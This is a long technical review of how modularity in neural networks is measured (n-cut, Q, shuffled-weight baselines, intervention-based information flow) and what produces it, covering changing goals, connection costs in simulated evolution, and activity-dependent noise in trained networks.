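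In many graphs the eigenvalues rise gradually with no clear gap, so the researcher has to choose k. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters but not with 2. They also found that some networks had an n-cut close to zero only because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because the score didn't reflect how most of the neurons were organised. Von Luxburg warns against treating spectral clustering as a black box that finds the correct clusters in any data.

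### The comparison with shuffled weights

A low n-cut can result from the distribution of weight sizes alone. If a layer has a few strong weights and many weak ones, some groups of neurons will be strongly linked wherever the strong weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network and record its n-cut. They do this 50 times and compare the results with the real network's n-cut. They call the real network's n-cut its absolute clusterability and the comparison its relative clusterability. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions has a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02.

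A network's n-cut and its comparison with shuffled versions of the network can lead to opposite conclusions. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that was meant to make small networks more clusterable. Before they removed any weak connections, the penalty had lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, which indicates greater clusterability, but shuffled versions of the penalised networks averaged 8.14. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that made almost any arrangement of them more clusterable, and the arrangement that training found was less clusterable than a typical random one.

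Shuffling the weights is a good way to check whether their arrangement matters. It can't show whether the clusters perform different functions, and any flaws in the graph also affect the test.

### Measuring what neurons do

One way to avoid these problems is to ignore the weights, run the network on many inputs, and check which neurons' activations rise and fall together. Neurons in the same layer usually have no direct connection, but if they respond to the same inputs, they may well belong to the same module.

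Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, point out that "doing the same thing" is ambiguous. Two neurons could respond to the same inputs (upstream similarity) or have the same effect on the output (downstream similarity). Suppose two neurons in a digit-reading network both detect a loop at the top of the picture, but one raises the score for 8 and the other raises the score for 9. They are similar only upstream. A third neuron that detects a loop at the bottom and raises the score for 8 is similar to the first only downstream.

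Lange and colleagues defined two upstream and two downstream measures of similarity between neurons. The upstream measures are the covariance of two neurons' activations across inputs, and how similarly the neurons respond to small changes in the pixels. The downstream measures are how similarly the two neurons affect the network's outputs when their activations change slightly, and how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation. Each measure has a normalised version that prevents a few highly variable neurons from dominating, giving eight in total. For each measure, Lange and colleagues treated the similarities between neurons in a layer as the edges of a graph and searched for the division with the highest Q.

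Lange and colleagues applied all eight measures to 249 trained networks that read handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The upstream measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, and so did the downstream measures, but the clusters from one family had little in common with those from the other. This difference between the families also appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. So a network's modules may depend on whether we define a neuron's function by its inputs or its effects. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether reading single digits has a modular solution, so the two families might match better on a task with clear parts.

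Their results also show that a high Q can be misleading. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at every step, raised Q far more than anything else they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q. It seems to have produced groups of nearly identical neurons, perhaps so that when one was off, another could supply the same information. Lange and colleagues say such groups have little to do with what people normally mean by a module. They also doubt that randomly placed edges, which Q uses to represent chance, are the right baseline for similarities between neurons.

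### A measure based on information

In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team tried to work out what properties a better measure should have. The team wanted it to score a particular division of a network into modules, and the network's own score would be that of its highest-scoring division. Two subnetworks that exchange no information should get the highest score, and a network should get the lowest if every pair of candidate modules shares the same amount of information. The measure should also work inside each module, because living things have modules within modules. Unlike Q and the n-cut, it should depend on the information that flows through the network rather than on its architecture, so a dead neuron should make no difference.

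The natural starting point is mutual information, the number of bits that the activation of one part, B, reveals about the activation of another, C:

I(B;C) = Σ P(b) · P(c|b) · log₂ [ P(c|b) / P(c) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values b and c, and P(c|b) is the probability that C has the value c when B has the value b. Real activations vary continuously, so the team suggests sorting them into about ten bins.

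However, mutual information measures everything B and C have in common, which may be more than the information that passes between them. The team imagines a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two completely separate modules. If many of the shadows in the training pictures belong to ducks, the two counts will rise and fall together. In the extreme case where half the pictures contain one duck with its shadow and the other half contain neither, the modules share one bit of information despite having no connections between them.

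If we subtract whatever B and C share only because both depend on the input, we remove too much. The input completely determines every activation in an ordinary network, so once we know the input, knowing B adds no information about C, and the corrected measure is always zero. Suppose B divides the input number by three and C adds the result to the original number. C uses B's answer, but the corrected measure is still zero. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) had raised both problems in *Quantifying causal influences*, for causal relationships in general.

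The team's solution is to intervene. The experimenter first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. They then run it again on the same data, but overwrite B with values drawn at random from that record, regardless of the input, and watch how C responds. This replaces P(c|b) with P(c|do(b)), the probability that C has the value c when someone forces B to have the value b:

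I(B→C) = Σ P(b) · P(c|do(b)) · log₂ [ P(c|do(b)) / P(c) ]

If the experimenter sets the duck module's output to seven ducks, the shadow count stays the same, so the measure is correctly zero. If they overwrite the result of the division by three, C's sum changes and the measure is positive.

### What the intervention misses

This formula was almost the same as the "information flow" formula that Ay and Polani had published in 2008. They differ only in the denominator, where the team uses the frequency of c in the normal run and Ay and Polani use its frequency during the interventions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains that Ay and Polani's interventions remove any relationship that comes from a common cause, which is what is needed in the ducks and shadows example.

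That difference can change the result from zero to infinity. Suppose the input A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, B copies A, and C is 1 only when A and B differ. In normal operation C is always 0. When the experimenter sets B at random, C is 1 half the time, so the team's formula divides ½ by zero and gives infinity. Ay and Polani's formula gives zero, because C is 1 half the time whichever value B has. Neither result makes sense, because for any given input, changing B always changes C. Janzing and colleagues use the same kind of either-or relationship as a counterexample to a simpler measure of causal strength, and also consider information flow unsatisfactory.

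*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that we can't expect information flow to obey a chain rule like the one that splits ordinary mutual information into contributions that add up. A researcher therefore can't calculate the flow from a whole module by adding up the flow from each of its neurons.

The team acknowledged that it had no proof and had tested the formula only with a thought experiment about coin tosses. It wasn't sure how to handle modules that span several layers and send information both ways. The formula also measures only the exchange between two given parts. To score a whole network, the team suggested measuring the exchange for every possible division into two parts and dividing the average by the minimum. This ratio has no finite value if two modules exchange nothing, because the minimum is then zero. A network of 64 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁸ such divisions,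 so one would have to sample them or find a substitute that needs less computation. The team also hadn't decided how to correct for lopsided divisions, which exchange little because one side is tiny.

Mattsson and colleagues had already used interventions to measure information in trained networks, which can take a lot of computation. They set all the neurons in a layer to random values and measured how much information reached the next layer. To reduce the computation, they shrank pictures of digits to 5 by 5 pixels, dropped half of the digits, and used hidden layers of six neurons, but they still needed ten million random samples for each measurement. They compared whole layers, so their results don't show whether a layer contains modules.

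More recent measures are narrower in scope. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines a module's isolation as the share of its total connection strength that stays inside it. Each of the two triangles has three internal edges and one external edge, so its isolation is 0.75. The paper's second measure compares the modules in the wiring with correlations in activity. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports Q alongside separate measures of whether two groups of neurons receive different inputs, connect to different outputs and correlate with different outputs. Both papers improve on measures that use wiring alone, but correlations still have the ducks-and-shadows problem.

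*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) returns to mutual information for a narrower purpose. Its networks have built-in modules and choose one for each picture, and the paper measures the mutual information between the picture's class and the chosen module. With two equally common classes, the measure is one bit if each class always goes to its own module and zero if the choice is random. Plain mutual information is suitable here because the aim is to measure which pictures a module handles, not what information it passes to other modules. But the method can't find modules in a network that didn't start with them. None of these newer measures is the measure of information flow that the team had in mind.

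### Neurons or directions

All the measures so far divide neurons into groups, so they can give very different scores to networks that do the same job equally well, such as the copying and rotating networks from the discussion of selection theorems. The copying network has a Q of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0, the best possible values for two groups. For the rotating network, no division has a Q above 0, and the lowest n-cut for two groups is 1.

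The AI Safety Camp team came to suspect that neurons might be the wrong units, partly because many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. A module could instead be a set of directions in activation space, where each neuron's activation is one coordinate. By that definition, the rotating network is just as modular as the copying one, because the sum and the difference of its hidden activations each depend on only one input. The team described this idea as at a very early stage.

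Allowing directions gives the search infinitely many options, so it will find more apparent modules by chance. The search also needs a way to compare groups of different sizes. Lange and colleagues tried to define modules as groups of neurons whose overall activity was dissimilar, but they went back to comparing neurons in pairs because the available measures were too sensitive to the number of neurons in a group.

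There is some evidence that individual neurons aren't arbitrary units. Lange and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights raised Q, although they had expected almost no effect because the penalty is the same for rotated weights. Their networks used ReLU and so lacked the exact symmetry of the linear example. This could have made training more likely to produce some arrangements of neurons than others, though not necessarily those with a division of labour.

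## Changing goals and costly connections in simulated evolution

Genetic algorithms rarely produce modules on their own, so they are useful for testing whether a suspected pressure leads to modularity. Biologists and computer scientists have tested goals that keep changing and penalties for connections in particular.

### The retina task

Much of the evidence comes from a toy problem called the retina task. A network receives an image of eight pixels, four wide and two high, each on or off. The four pixels on each side may form an "object", which is one of several target patterns that differ slightly between left and right. In the AND version, the correct answer is yes only if both sides contain an object. In the OR version, one object is enough. Only 256 images are possible, so researchers can test every network on all of them.

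An engineer would probably build one module for each side and a small final part, which can be a single neuron, to combine their answers. Suppose each module outputs 1 for "object" and −1 for "no object", and the last neuron adds the two outputs and a bias. With a bias of −1, the total is positive only if both modules output 1. With a bias of 1, it is positive if either of them does. The network can therefore switch from AND to OR by changing only the bias.

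*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) notes that the evolved networks tend to be non-modular, even though dividing the task into its two halves can help evolution. Researchers have therefore used versions of the task to study which pressures encourage modules.

### Goals that keep changing

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested in 2005 that the missing pressure towards modularity was a changing environment. An animal whose surroundings get colder faces a new problem overall, but it still has to find food and move around much as before. In the simulated equivalent, called "modularly varying goals", the goal changes repeatedly while its sub-tasks stay the same.

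Kashtan and Alon tried this on two kinds of system. The first was a logic circuit made of NAND gates, which output 0 if both their inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The circuit had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and had to compute whether x differed from y and w differed from z. The alternative goal replaced "and" with "or". *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of each result. With a fixed goal, evolution produced a circuit of 10 gates with no clear division into modules. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Two of them each compared one pair of inputs, and the third combined their results. Only a few connections changed at each switch.

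The second system was a small neural network for the retina task. With the AND goal alone, the evolved networks were non-modular. When the goal alternated between AND and OR, they developed one module for each side of the image and a small final part that changed with the goal.

In later simulations, evolution also reached a goal sooner when the goal alternated with related ones, even though it then spent only part of its time on that goal. The advantage grew with the goal's difficulty. For logic circuits, the speedup was roughly proportional to the time needed under a fixed goal, raised to the power 0.7, so a goal that took ten times as long had a speedup about five times as large. Goals that changed at random, without shared sub-tasks, usually disrupted the search and produced no modules, so changing goals alone don't create the pressure towards modularity.

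### Fewer parameters to change

The usual explanation is that modular networks adapt faster. When the goal changes, a modular network may only need new parameters in one module. In a non-modular network, almost any parameter can affect everything, so nearly all of them may have to change. If the module contains 0.1% of the parameters, searching only within it reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of a thousand.

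The number of possible settings falls much further. The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved for the retina task had up to 129 parameters with five possible values each, giving about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Thirteen parameters, about a tenth of the total, have only 1.2 billion. Evolution doesn't try combinations one by one, so the search time falls by much less than the number of combinations, and by an amount that depends on the search method. The AI Safety Camp team guessed that for gradient descent close to a minimum, the time grows at a rate between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. Changing a tenth as many parameters would then be three to ten times as fast.

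The team also tried to define a modular change of goal, which earlier researchers had mostly left to intuition. It called a change from one goal to another modular if there are two networks, one that does well on each goal, whose parameters differ only within a single module. A commenter pointed out that this definition could make any change count as modular. If a tenth of a network's parameters are enough to achieve either goal, the two networks can differ in that tenth and share the useless nine-tenths. Discarding the irrelevant parameters first might help, but that would require a definition of "irrelevant".

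Even a better definition would leave a gap in the argument. It would guarantee that a suitable modular network exists, but some tangled networks may happen to need even fewer changes, and evolution could find those instead. The team admitted that it should have taken this possibility seriously earlier.

### A case with an exact solution

Kashtan and colleagues found a system simple enough to analyse with algebra. It has two inputs and two outputs, and what evolves is the set of four numbers that connect them:

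y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

y₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂

The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). The second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Fitness falls with the squared error and, much more weakly, with the size of the four numbers:

fitness = constant − squared error − ε(a₁₁² + a₁₂² + a₂₁² + a₂₂²)

Here ε is small, because getting the right output matters more than saving on connections.

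For the first output, the first goal requires only that a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The values 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do ½ and ½. The sum of squares is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second, so the equal mixture has the lower cost. The same is true of the second output, so the fittest system has ½ in all four places, and each output depends on both inputs. The second goal requires that a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, and by itself it also leads to a mixture. Only 1 and 0 satisfy both equations, so when the two goals alternate, the numbers settle very close to the modular solution, in which each output depends on one input. If the alternation stops, they drift back to a mixture.

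The model also explains the speedup. Kashtan and colleagues let the four numbers follow the gradient of the fitness function. Under the first goal, a₁₁ and a₁₂ quickly reach values that add up to 1, then move slowly towards the equal mixture, because only the small cost still moves them. The rates of these two stages are 2(2 + ε) and 2ε, or 4.02 and 0.02 if ε is 0.01, so the second stage is about 200 times slower. When the goals alternate very quickly, the system in effect follows the gradient of the average of the two fitness functions. The rate is then 2(1 + ε), or 2.02, in every direction, so there is no slow stage.

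This proves that changing goals can favour modules, but the system has no hidden layer, which makes the problem much easier. The four numbers are both its behaviour and its wiring, so two goals that determine the behaviour also determine the wiring. With a hidden layer, different wirings can produce the same behaviour. For example, the copying and rotating networks from the discussion of selection theorems each satisfy both goals, so alternating between the goals would not favour the modular one.

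The example also leaves out adaptation, because the same four numbers satisfy both goals and nothing has to change when the goal switches. It therefore can't test the argument about fewer parameters. Kashtan and colleagues call the two-input version a degenerate case of modularly varying goals and use it to introduce larger systems.

### A replication that failed

The AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat the 2005 experiment with neural networks, but the networks were just as non-modular when the goal alternated between AND and OR as when it was fixed. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and how parents were chosen made no difference.

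The replication wasn't exact, because the team used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for choosing parents and didn't attempt the experiment with logic circuits. The team argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested shouldn't depend on such details.

Other experiments suggest that the effect does depend on details. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) report in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that changing goals promote modularity only at certain rates of change, and can fail to do so in other types of network. However, Clune and colleagues did see the effect in the retina task, with mutations that worked in essentially the same way as Kashtan and Alon's. At the most favourable rate of change, alternating goals raised modularity about as much as a connection cost did. Kashtan and Alon's 2005 result was therefore probably not a fluke, but the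 effect seems too sensitive to conditions to explain modularity in general.

The team's explanation was that the same switch had been repeated too many times during evolution. If the goal alternates between AND and OR hundreds of times, selection can produce a tangled network that is only a small change away from solving the other goal. That network would adapt very well to this switch but no better than other tangled networks to anything new. When Clune and colleagues tested how quickly their networks adapted, they changed the goal only once, after the networks had evolved, so selection could not have prepared the networks for the change. The other explanation the team considered was that its algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions.

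To separate the two, the team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same sub-tasks and never using one twice, so that preparing for a particular switch would be useless. For a modern image network, the team suggested showing it two handwritten digits, M₁ and M₂, and training it to output a × M₁ + b × M₂. The numbers a and b would change during training and would affect the network only through the loss.

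In June 2022 the team listed this proposal among ten experiments it hoped others would run. The team had several theories but only one person coding experiments, and it still considered the 2005 result unreplicated. Kashtan had kept the original code and was willing to share it.

One reader tried the experiment with digits. In some runs, the network always had to add the two digits. In others, a and b were random whole numbers from −8 to 8, excluding 0. They changed after every ten of the hundred passes through the training data, and both were set to 1 for the last ten. The reader replaced one of the digits and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. If each digit has its own module, changing one digit should not change the activations in the other digit's module. The relative change averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over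 roughly four runs of each.

That fall of about a fifth is weak evidence for modules. The reader wasn't satisfied with the measure, which can fall for unrelated reasons. For example, adding a large constant to every activation leaves the changes the same size but makes them smaller relative to the activations. Once or twice, a network trained on varying goals also failed to learn anything. No title in *Modularity*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject up to July 2025, mentions a larger test or a successful replication.

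### Making connections costly

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Neuroscientists had long suspected that pressure to limit wiring might produce modules, because a brain under that pressure might end up with most of its connections inside compact groups.

In the main experiment, the cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The pixels and the output had fixed positions on a plane, and the researchers placed the hidden neurons where they made this sum smallest. In another version, the cost was the number of connections. Neither version took the connections' weights into account or limited how many connections a network could have.

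Clune and colleagues kept the connection cost separate from the performance score instead of subtracting it. Their algorithm compared networks in pairs, and in three-quarters of the comparisons only performance counted. In the rest, one network beat another if it was at least as good on both performance and cost and strictly better on one of them. A low-cost network that gave wrong answers therefore had little chance of taking over the population.

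Each run started with 1,000 random networks with at most 14 hidden neurons. The researchers did 50 runs with a penalty on connections and 50 in which only performance counted, and examined the best network from each. They used separate runs to test how quickly networks with a perfect score could adapt to the other version of the task.

| | With connection cost | Performance only |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
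| Median share of images classified correctly | 100% | 98% |
| Runs with left and right pixels in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 39% | 0% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 12 | 222.5 |

A score of 98% means about five mistakes in 256 images. The AI Safety Camp team claims in its summary that the best networks evolved without a connection cost outperformed the best ones evolved with one. That can't be right, because at least half the runs with the cost ended with a perfect score.

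The connection cost also made perfect scores easier to reach. To collect 50 perfect networks for the AND task, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. They suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to get right. The same advantage could have sped up adaptation, so modularity may not explain the whole difference between 3 and 65 generations.

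To find out why connection cost produced modules, the researchers ran another search for the best-performing network at every combination of cost and modularity. Networks that performed the task perfectly could be modular or non-modular, but among the lower-cost ones, modularity rose as cost fell, and the lowest-cost networks were modular. A selection theorem might establish a pattern like this for a whole class of tasks, but this result comes from a search on one task, and the search might have missed better networks.

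Several checks support the view that the connection cost produced the modularity. A second objective made of random numbers didn't have the same effect. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them didn't either. When the researchers shuffled the pixels so that the two halves of the image no longer lay side by side, Q was still 0.35 with the cost, which means the modules didn't depend on that layout.

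Some of the rise in Q comes from sparse wiring rather than a division of labour. Clune and colleagues also gave the networks a task that required information from all eight pixels and had no natural division into parts. The connection cost raised Q there too, though to a lower level than in the retina task. Random networks with low costs also tended to have higher Q scores, whatever their performance. The better evidence for a division of labour is that the pixels from the two sides ended up in different modules, but this happened in only 56% of runs with a connection cost.

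Connection costs have produced modules in other experiments. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to compare five pairs of inputs, and those with a connection cost developed a module for each pair in nearly every run. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that learned during their simulated lifetimes which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter. Those that evolved with a connection cost were more modular, learned faster and forgot less when the season changed. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led to modules inside larger modules. Clune and Mouret worked on all of these studies, but Clune and colleagues mention that a different research group had obtained the main result with evolved computer chip designs.

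### Which costs favour modules

Whether a penalty favours modules depends on what it measures. The copying and rotating networks perform the same task, as do the modular and mixed solutions to the first goal in the two-input, two-output model, so we can compare each pair under three penalties.

| Penalty | Copying network | Rotating network | Modular solution | Mixed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
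| Number of connections | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A penalty on the number of connections is lower for the modular design in both pairs. A penalty on absolute weights is lower for copying than for rotating, but equal for both designs in the second pair. A penalty on squared weights is equal for both designs in the first pair and lower for the mixture in the second, because two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The squared lengths that Clune and colleagues used are different from squared weights, because a connection's length doesn't depend on its weight.

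With absolute weights, the copying task has a small selection theorem of its own. If the network rotates its inputs by an angle θ, the penalty is

4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

This is 4 when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and larger at every other angle. No other choice of weights gets below 4, and only copying networks reach it, apart from harmless variations such as swapping the hidden units or flipping signs. Every optimal network is therefore modular, which isn't true with squared weights. But the theorem covers only one tiny linear task, and it describes the best networks rather than the ones a search would find.

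A connection cost won't make the outputs depend on different inputs if the task doesn't require them to. For the first goal in the second pair, both outputs could depend only on the first input. That network has two connections, as many as the modular solution, and gives the right answer whenever the inputs are (1, 1).

### Fewer connections without modules

In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved reservoir networks to predict a chaotic system. A reservoir is a random network whose neurons feed back into one another. Its internal connections stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the output layer. Over the generations, evolution removed more than half of the wiring without producing modules. The average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29, while the average modularity score,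 Q, stayed within about 0.002 of zero.

Dehghani concludes that selection held modularity at an intermediate level, because most networks were near 0.44 on a scale from 0 for the lowest Q in the population to 1 for the highest. But Q ranged only from −0.028 to 0.036, so 0.44 on this scale corresponds to a Q of about zero, which means the typical network had no modules by Dehghani's measure. The values aren't directly comparable with those of Clune and colleagues, because Dehghani's method of finding groups doesn't search for the division with the highest Q.

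The two experiments don't conflict, because selection in Dehghani's experiment couldn't act on individual connections. The algorithm adjusted five general settings, such as the size of the network and the number of connections per neuron, and then generated the connections at random. It could make the wiring sparser, but it couldn't cut the links between two groups while keeping the ones inside them. The algorithm that Clune and colleagues used could cut links selectively. The comparison suggests that reducing the number of connections isn't enough to produce modules, and that selection also has to act on where the connections go.

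### Specialisation, mutation and duplication

Other explanations need neither a penalty on connections nor a changing environment. In the gene networks that Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated, modules were a side effect of selection for new patterns of gene activity. An organism may need partly different patterns in different parts of its body, and the same gene network has to be able to produce them all, whereas a network under alternating goals has to meet only one goal at a time. Modules apparently reduced interference between groups of genes.

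A follow-up paper, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, again found that selection for a second pattern increased modularity, and that the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections. Specialisation and sparse wiring may therefore reinforce each other, and penalising connections could strengthen modularity that first arose for another reason.

In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target patterns alternated, and modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the relevant genes were involved in the alternation. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's more successful attempt, networks had to satisfy both targets together. But the two models also represented genes differently and exposed them to different disturbances, so the timing may not explain the different results.

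Mutations are another possible source of modules. Friedlander and colleagues studied a common type that adds a random number to the strength of an interaction. This type rarely produces modules because, if two potential modules have no link between them, adding almost any random number creates a link. If a mutation multiplied the strength by a random number instead, a link of zero strength would stay at zero. In the retina experiments of Clune and colleagues, however, frequent removal of connections didn't produce modules without a penalty for connections. The effect of biased mutations may therefore depend on the system.

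*Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) tested whether large networks would evolve modules simply because modules compute more efficiently. Earlier work had found that large modular networks were slightly more efficient than non-modular ones. When the connections evolved gradually, however, every simulation got stuck at a non-modular design, because small steps didn't lead to the better modular designs. Copying an existing piece of the network in one step appeared to be a workable route. Genomes do sometimes duplicate genes, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't copy parts of a network, so this explanation is harder to apply to trained networks.

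### Modular organisms without costly wiring

The AI Safety Camp team doubted that connection costs could be the main reason for modules in nature, because those costs should then be important almost everywhere that modules occur. Wiring clearly takes a lot of resources in a brain, but many modular systems have no wires. Bacteria, for example, send signals with molecules, and it isn't obvious that an extra signal uses much of their resources.

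Clune and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest evidence for selection against costly connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. They suggest less obvious costs elsewhere. A gene has limited room nearby for the molecules that regulate it, and extra regulatory DNA takes more time and material to copy. A protein also has limited surface for binding to other proteins. These costs are plausible, but the researchers call for further study of them.

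The team thought distance was a better general explanation than the number of connections. Cells mostly affect their neighbours, through chemical signals or by pushing and pulling on them. Cells that must interact a lot to perform a task therefore need to be close together, and space limits how many can be. This could produce local groups even if adding connections between neighbours carried no penalty. Artificial neurons in an ordinary network have no positions, so they have no equivalent limit unless a researcher adds one.

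It is also unclear whether changing goals explain natural modules, because nobody knows how many environments change in the right way or quickly enough. Bacteria offer some supporting evidence, since their metabolic networks tend to be more modular when their environments change more often, but this is only a correlation. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost could first make some organisms modular enough to adapt faster, because selection for faster adaptation can't favour modular organisms until then. In their simulations, networks with both a connection cost and alternating goals became more modular than networks with either one alone.

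## Noise and activity costs in trained networks

A connection cost works well in simulated evolution because selection can remove whole connections. Gradient descent only adjusts their strengths, and the usual penalty on strength, the sum of squared weights, doesn't favour the copying network over the rotating one. Biological neurons face two other pressures that researchers can add to ordinary training. Their firing is noisy, and it uses energy. Either pressure can make gradient descent produce modules, but only under certain conditions.

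### Noise that grows with activity

Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete tested the effect of noise in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their networks had four inputs and four outputs, and each output had to match its own randomly generated function of one input, so four small, separate networks could do the job. The researchers trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, which had ample room to mix the four computations. The neurons used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero.

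At every step of training, the researchers added a random number to each hidden neuron's activation, h. These numbers averaged zero and had a variance of

σ² · |h|^α

where σ sets the overall strength of the noise and α sets how much it depends on activity. If α is 0, the noise is additive, and all neurons get the same amount. If α is 1, the variance is proportional to the activation, which resembles the Poisson statistics of some real neurons. If α is 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its typical size is a fixed percentage of the activation. With σ at 0.1, a neuron with an activation of 4 has a typical noise of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases.

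When α was 1 or 2, the networks developed four groups of neurons, one for each input, and the gap in the eigenvalues came after the fourth eigenvalue. Without noise, or when α was 0, the networks stayed mixed.

Additive noise didn't produce modules, although a simple argument that noise should favour them seems to apply to it. In a mixed network, the first output may be connected to the second input, which is irrelevant to it, by several paths whose effects cancel. Noise disturbs each path differently, so the effects no longer cancel exactly and the irrelevant input affects the output. A short calculation explains why additive noise is different.

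### From noise to a penalty

Take a network with one hidden layer, and let w_kj be the weight from hidden neuron j to output k. If neuron j receives the noise η_j, output k changes by

Σ_j w_kj · η_j

The noise averages zero and is independent between neurons, so when we square this change and average it, all the cross terms disappear. Summed over the outputs, the noise raises the expected squared error by

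σ² · Σ_j Σ_k w_kj² · |h_j|^α

On average, training with noise in the hidden layer amounts to training without noise and adding this expression to the loss. For additive noise (α = 0), the last factor is always 1, so the expression is a penalty on the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the outgoing weights leaves that sum unchanged, so mixing doesn't increase the penalty.

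For α above 0, the penalty on each neuron is its activity multiplied by the strength of its outgoing connections. Qian and colleagues call this the weighted-activity regulariser. For deeper networks they sum the same expression over the layers, which is an approximation because it ignores how noise from one layer passes through the later ones. Even so, networks trained with the regulariser and no noise became modular for α = 1 and α = 2.

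The copying and rotating networks show how much depends on α and the data. Both have linear hidden units. The table gives each network's penalty divided by σ².

| Noise | Inputs | Copying network | Rotating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | any | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 2, the two networks have the same activity cost on every input, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared activations. This agrees with a control experiment in which Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to reproduce its four inputs. Under multiplicative noise, the network's connections remained dense and formed no modules.

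With α = 1, the result depends on the inputs. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, rotating, which mixes them, has a slightly lower average penalty than copying (about 0.94 compared with 1). If only one input at a time differs from zero, copying has the lower penalty. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network on inputs of this second kind with α = 1, and it became modular.

The argument for nonlinear networks is only a rough one. It implies that the effect should be weaker when the activation function f levels off at high total inputs. As expected, tanh and the sigmoid, which both level off in this way, led to less modular networks than ReLU.

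The value of α also determines whether a network can lower the penalty by scaling up its activations, without reorganising anything. Making a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth if α is 1 and to a hundredth if α is 0. Rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged only if α is 2.

### Comparisons with other penalties

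Qian and colleagues also tried several better-known penalties on the task with four curves. A penalty on squared weights produced no modules, as the calculation predicts. A penalty on squared activations produced modules but left many neurons permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because it barely penalises activity in a neuron with very weak outgoing connections, so the neuron can come back into use.

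Dropout also produced modules. Switching a neuron off at random changes its activation by −h, so the variance of the disturbance grows with h², as it does with multiplicative noise. The groups of neurons match the four known parts of the task, so this result is harder to dismiss than that of Lange and colleagues, where dropout seems to have produced near-duplicate neurons.

Qian and colleagues found that a penalty on absolute weights produced sparse connections, which they classed as non-modular. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation for the copying task, in which every optimal network under this penalty is modular. The two results may be compatible, because copying four inputs takes only four hidden neurons. A network that copied them with the smallest possible penalty would leave most of its 32 hidden neurons unused, and Qian and colleagues report that very sparse wiring makes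 their eigenvalues unstable.

The best evidence that the weighted-activity regulariser finds a real division of labour comes from two tasks that require some mixing of signals. In both, the network mixed signals almost only where the task required it. The first task required combining the second and third inputs before applying the curves. The network's first hidden layer had three groups of neurons, one of which handled both of these inputs, and its later layers had four. The second task required applying the curves first and then combining two of the results. All the hidden layers in that network had four groups, and the mixing took place in the final step.

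### The price in accuracy and data

Stronger noise produced clearer modules but made the networks less accurate, even when they were tested without noise. The researchers measured this trade-off in networks that were small for their task. The main experiments used σ = 0.1, which was close to the point where the two effects balanced.

The need for data is a more serious limit. Qian and colleagues varied the number of separate curves, D, and recorded how many training examples a network needed before the weighted-activity regulariser made it modular. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with D.

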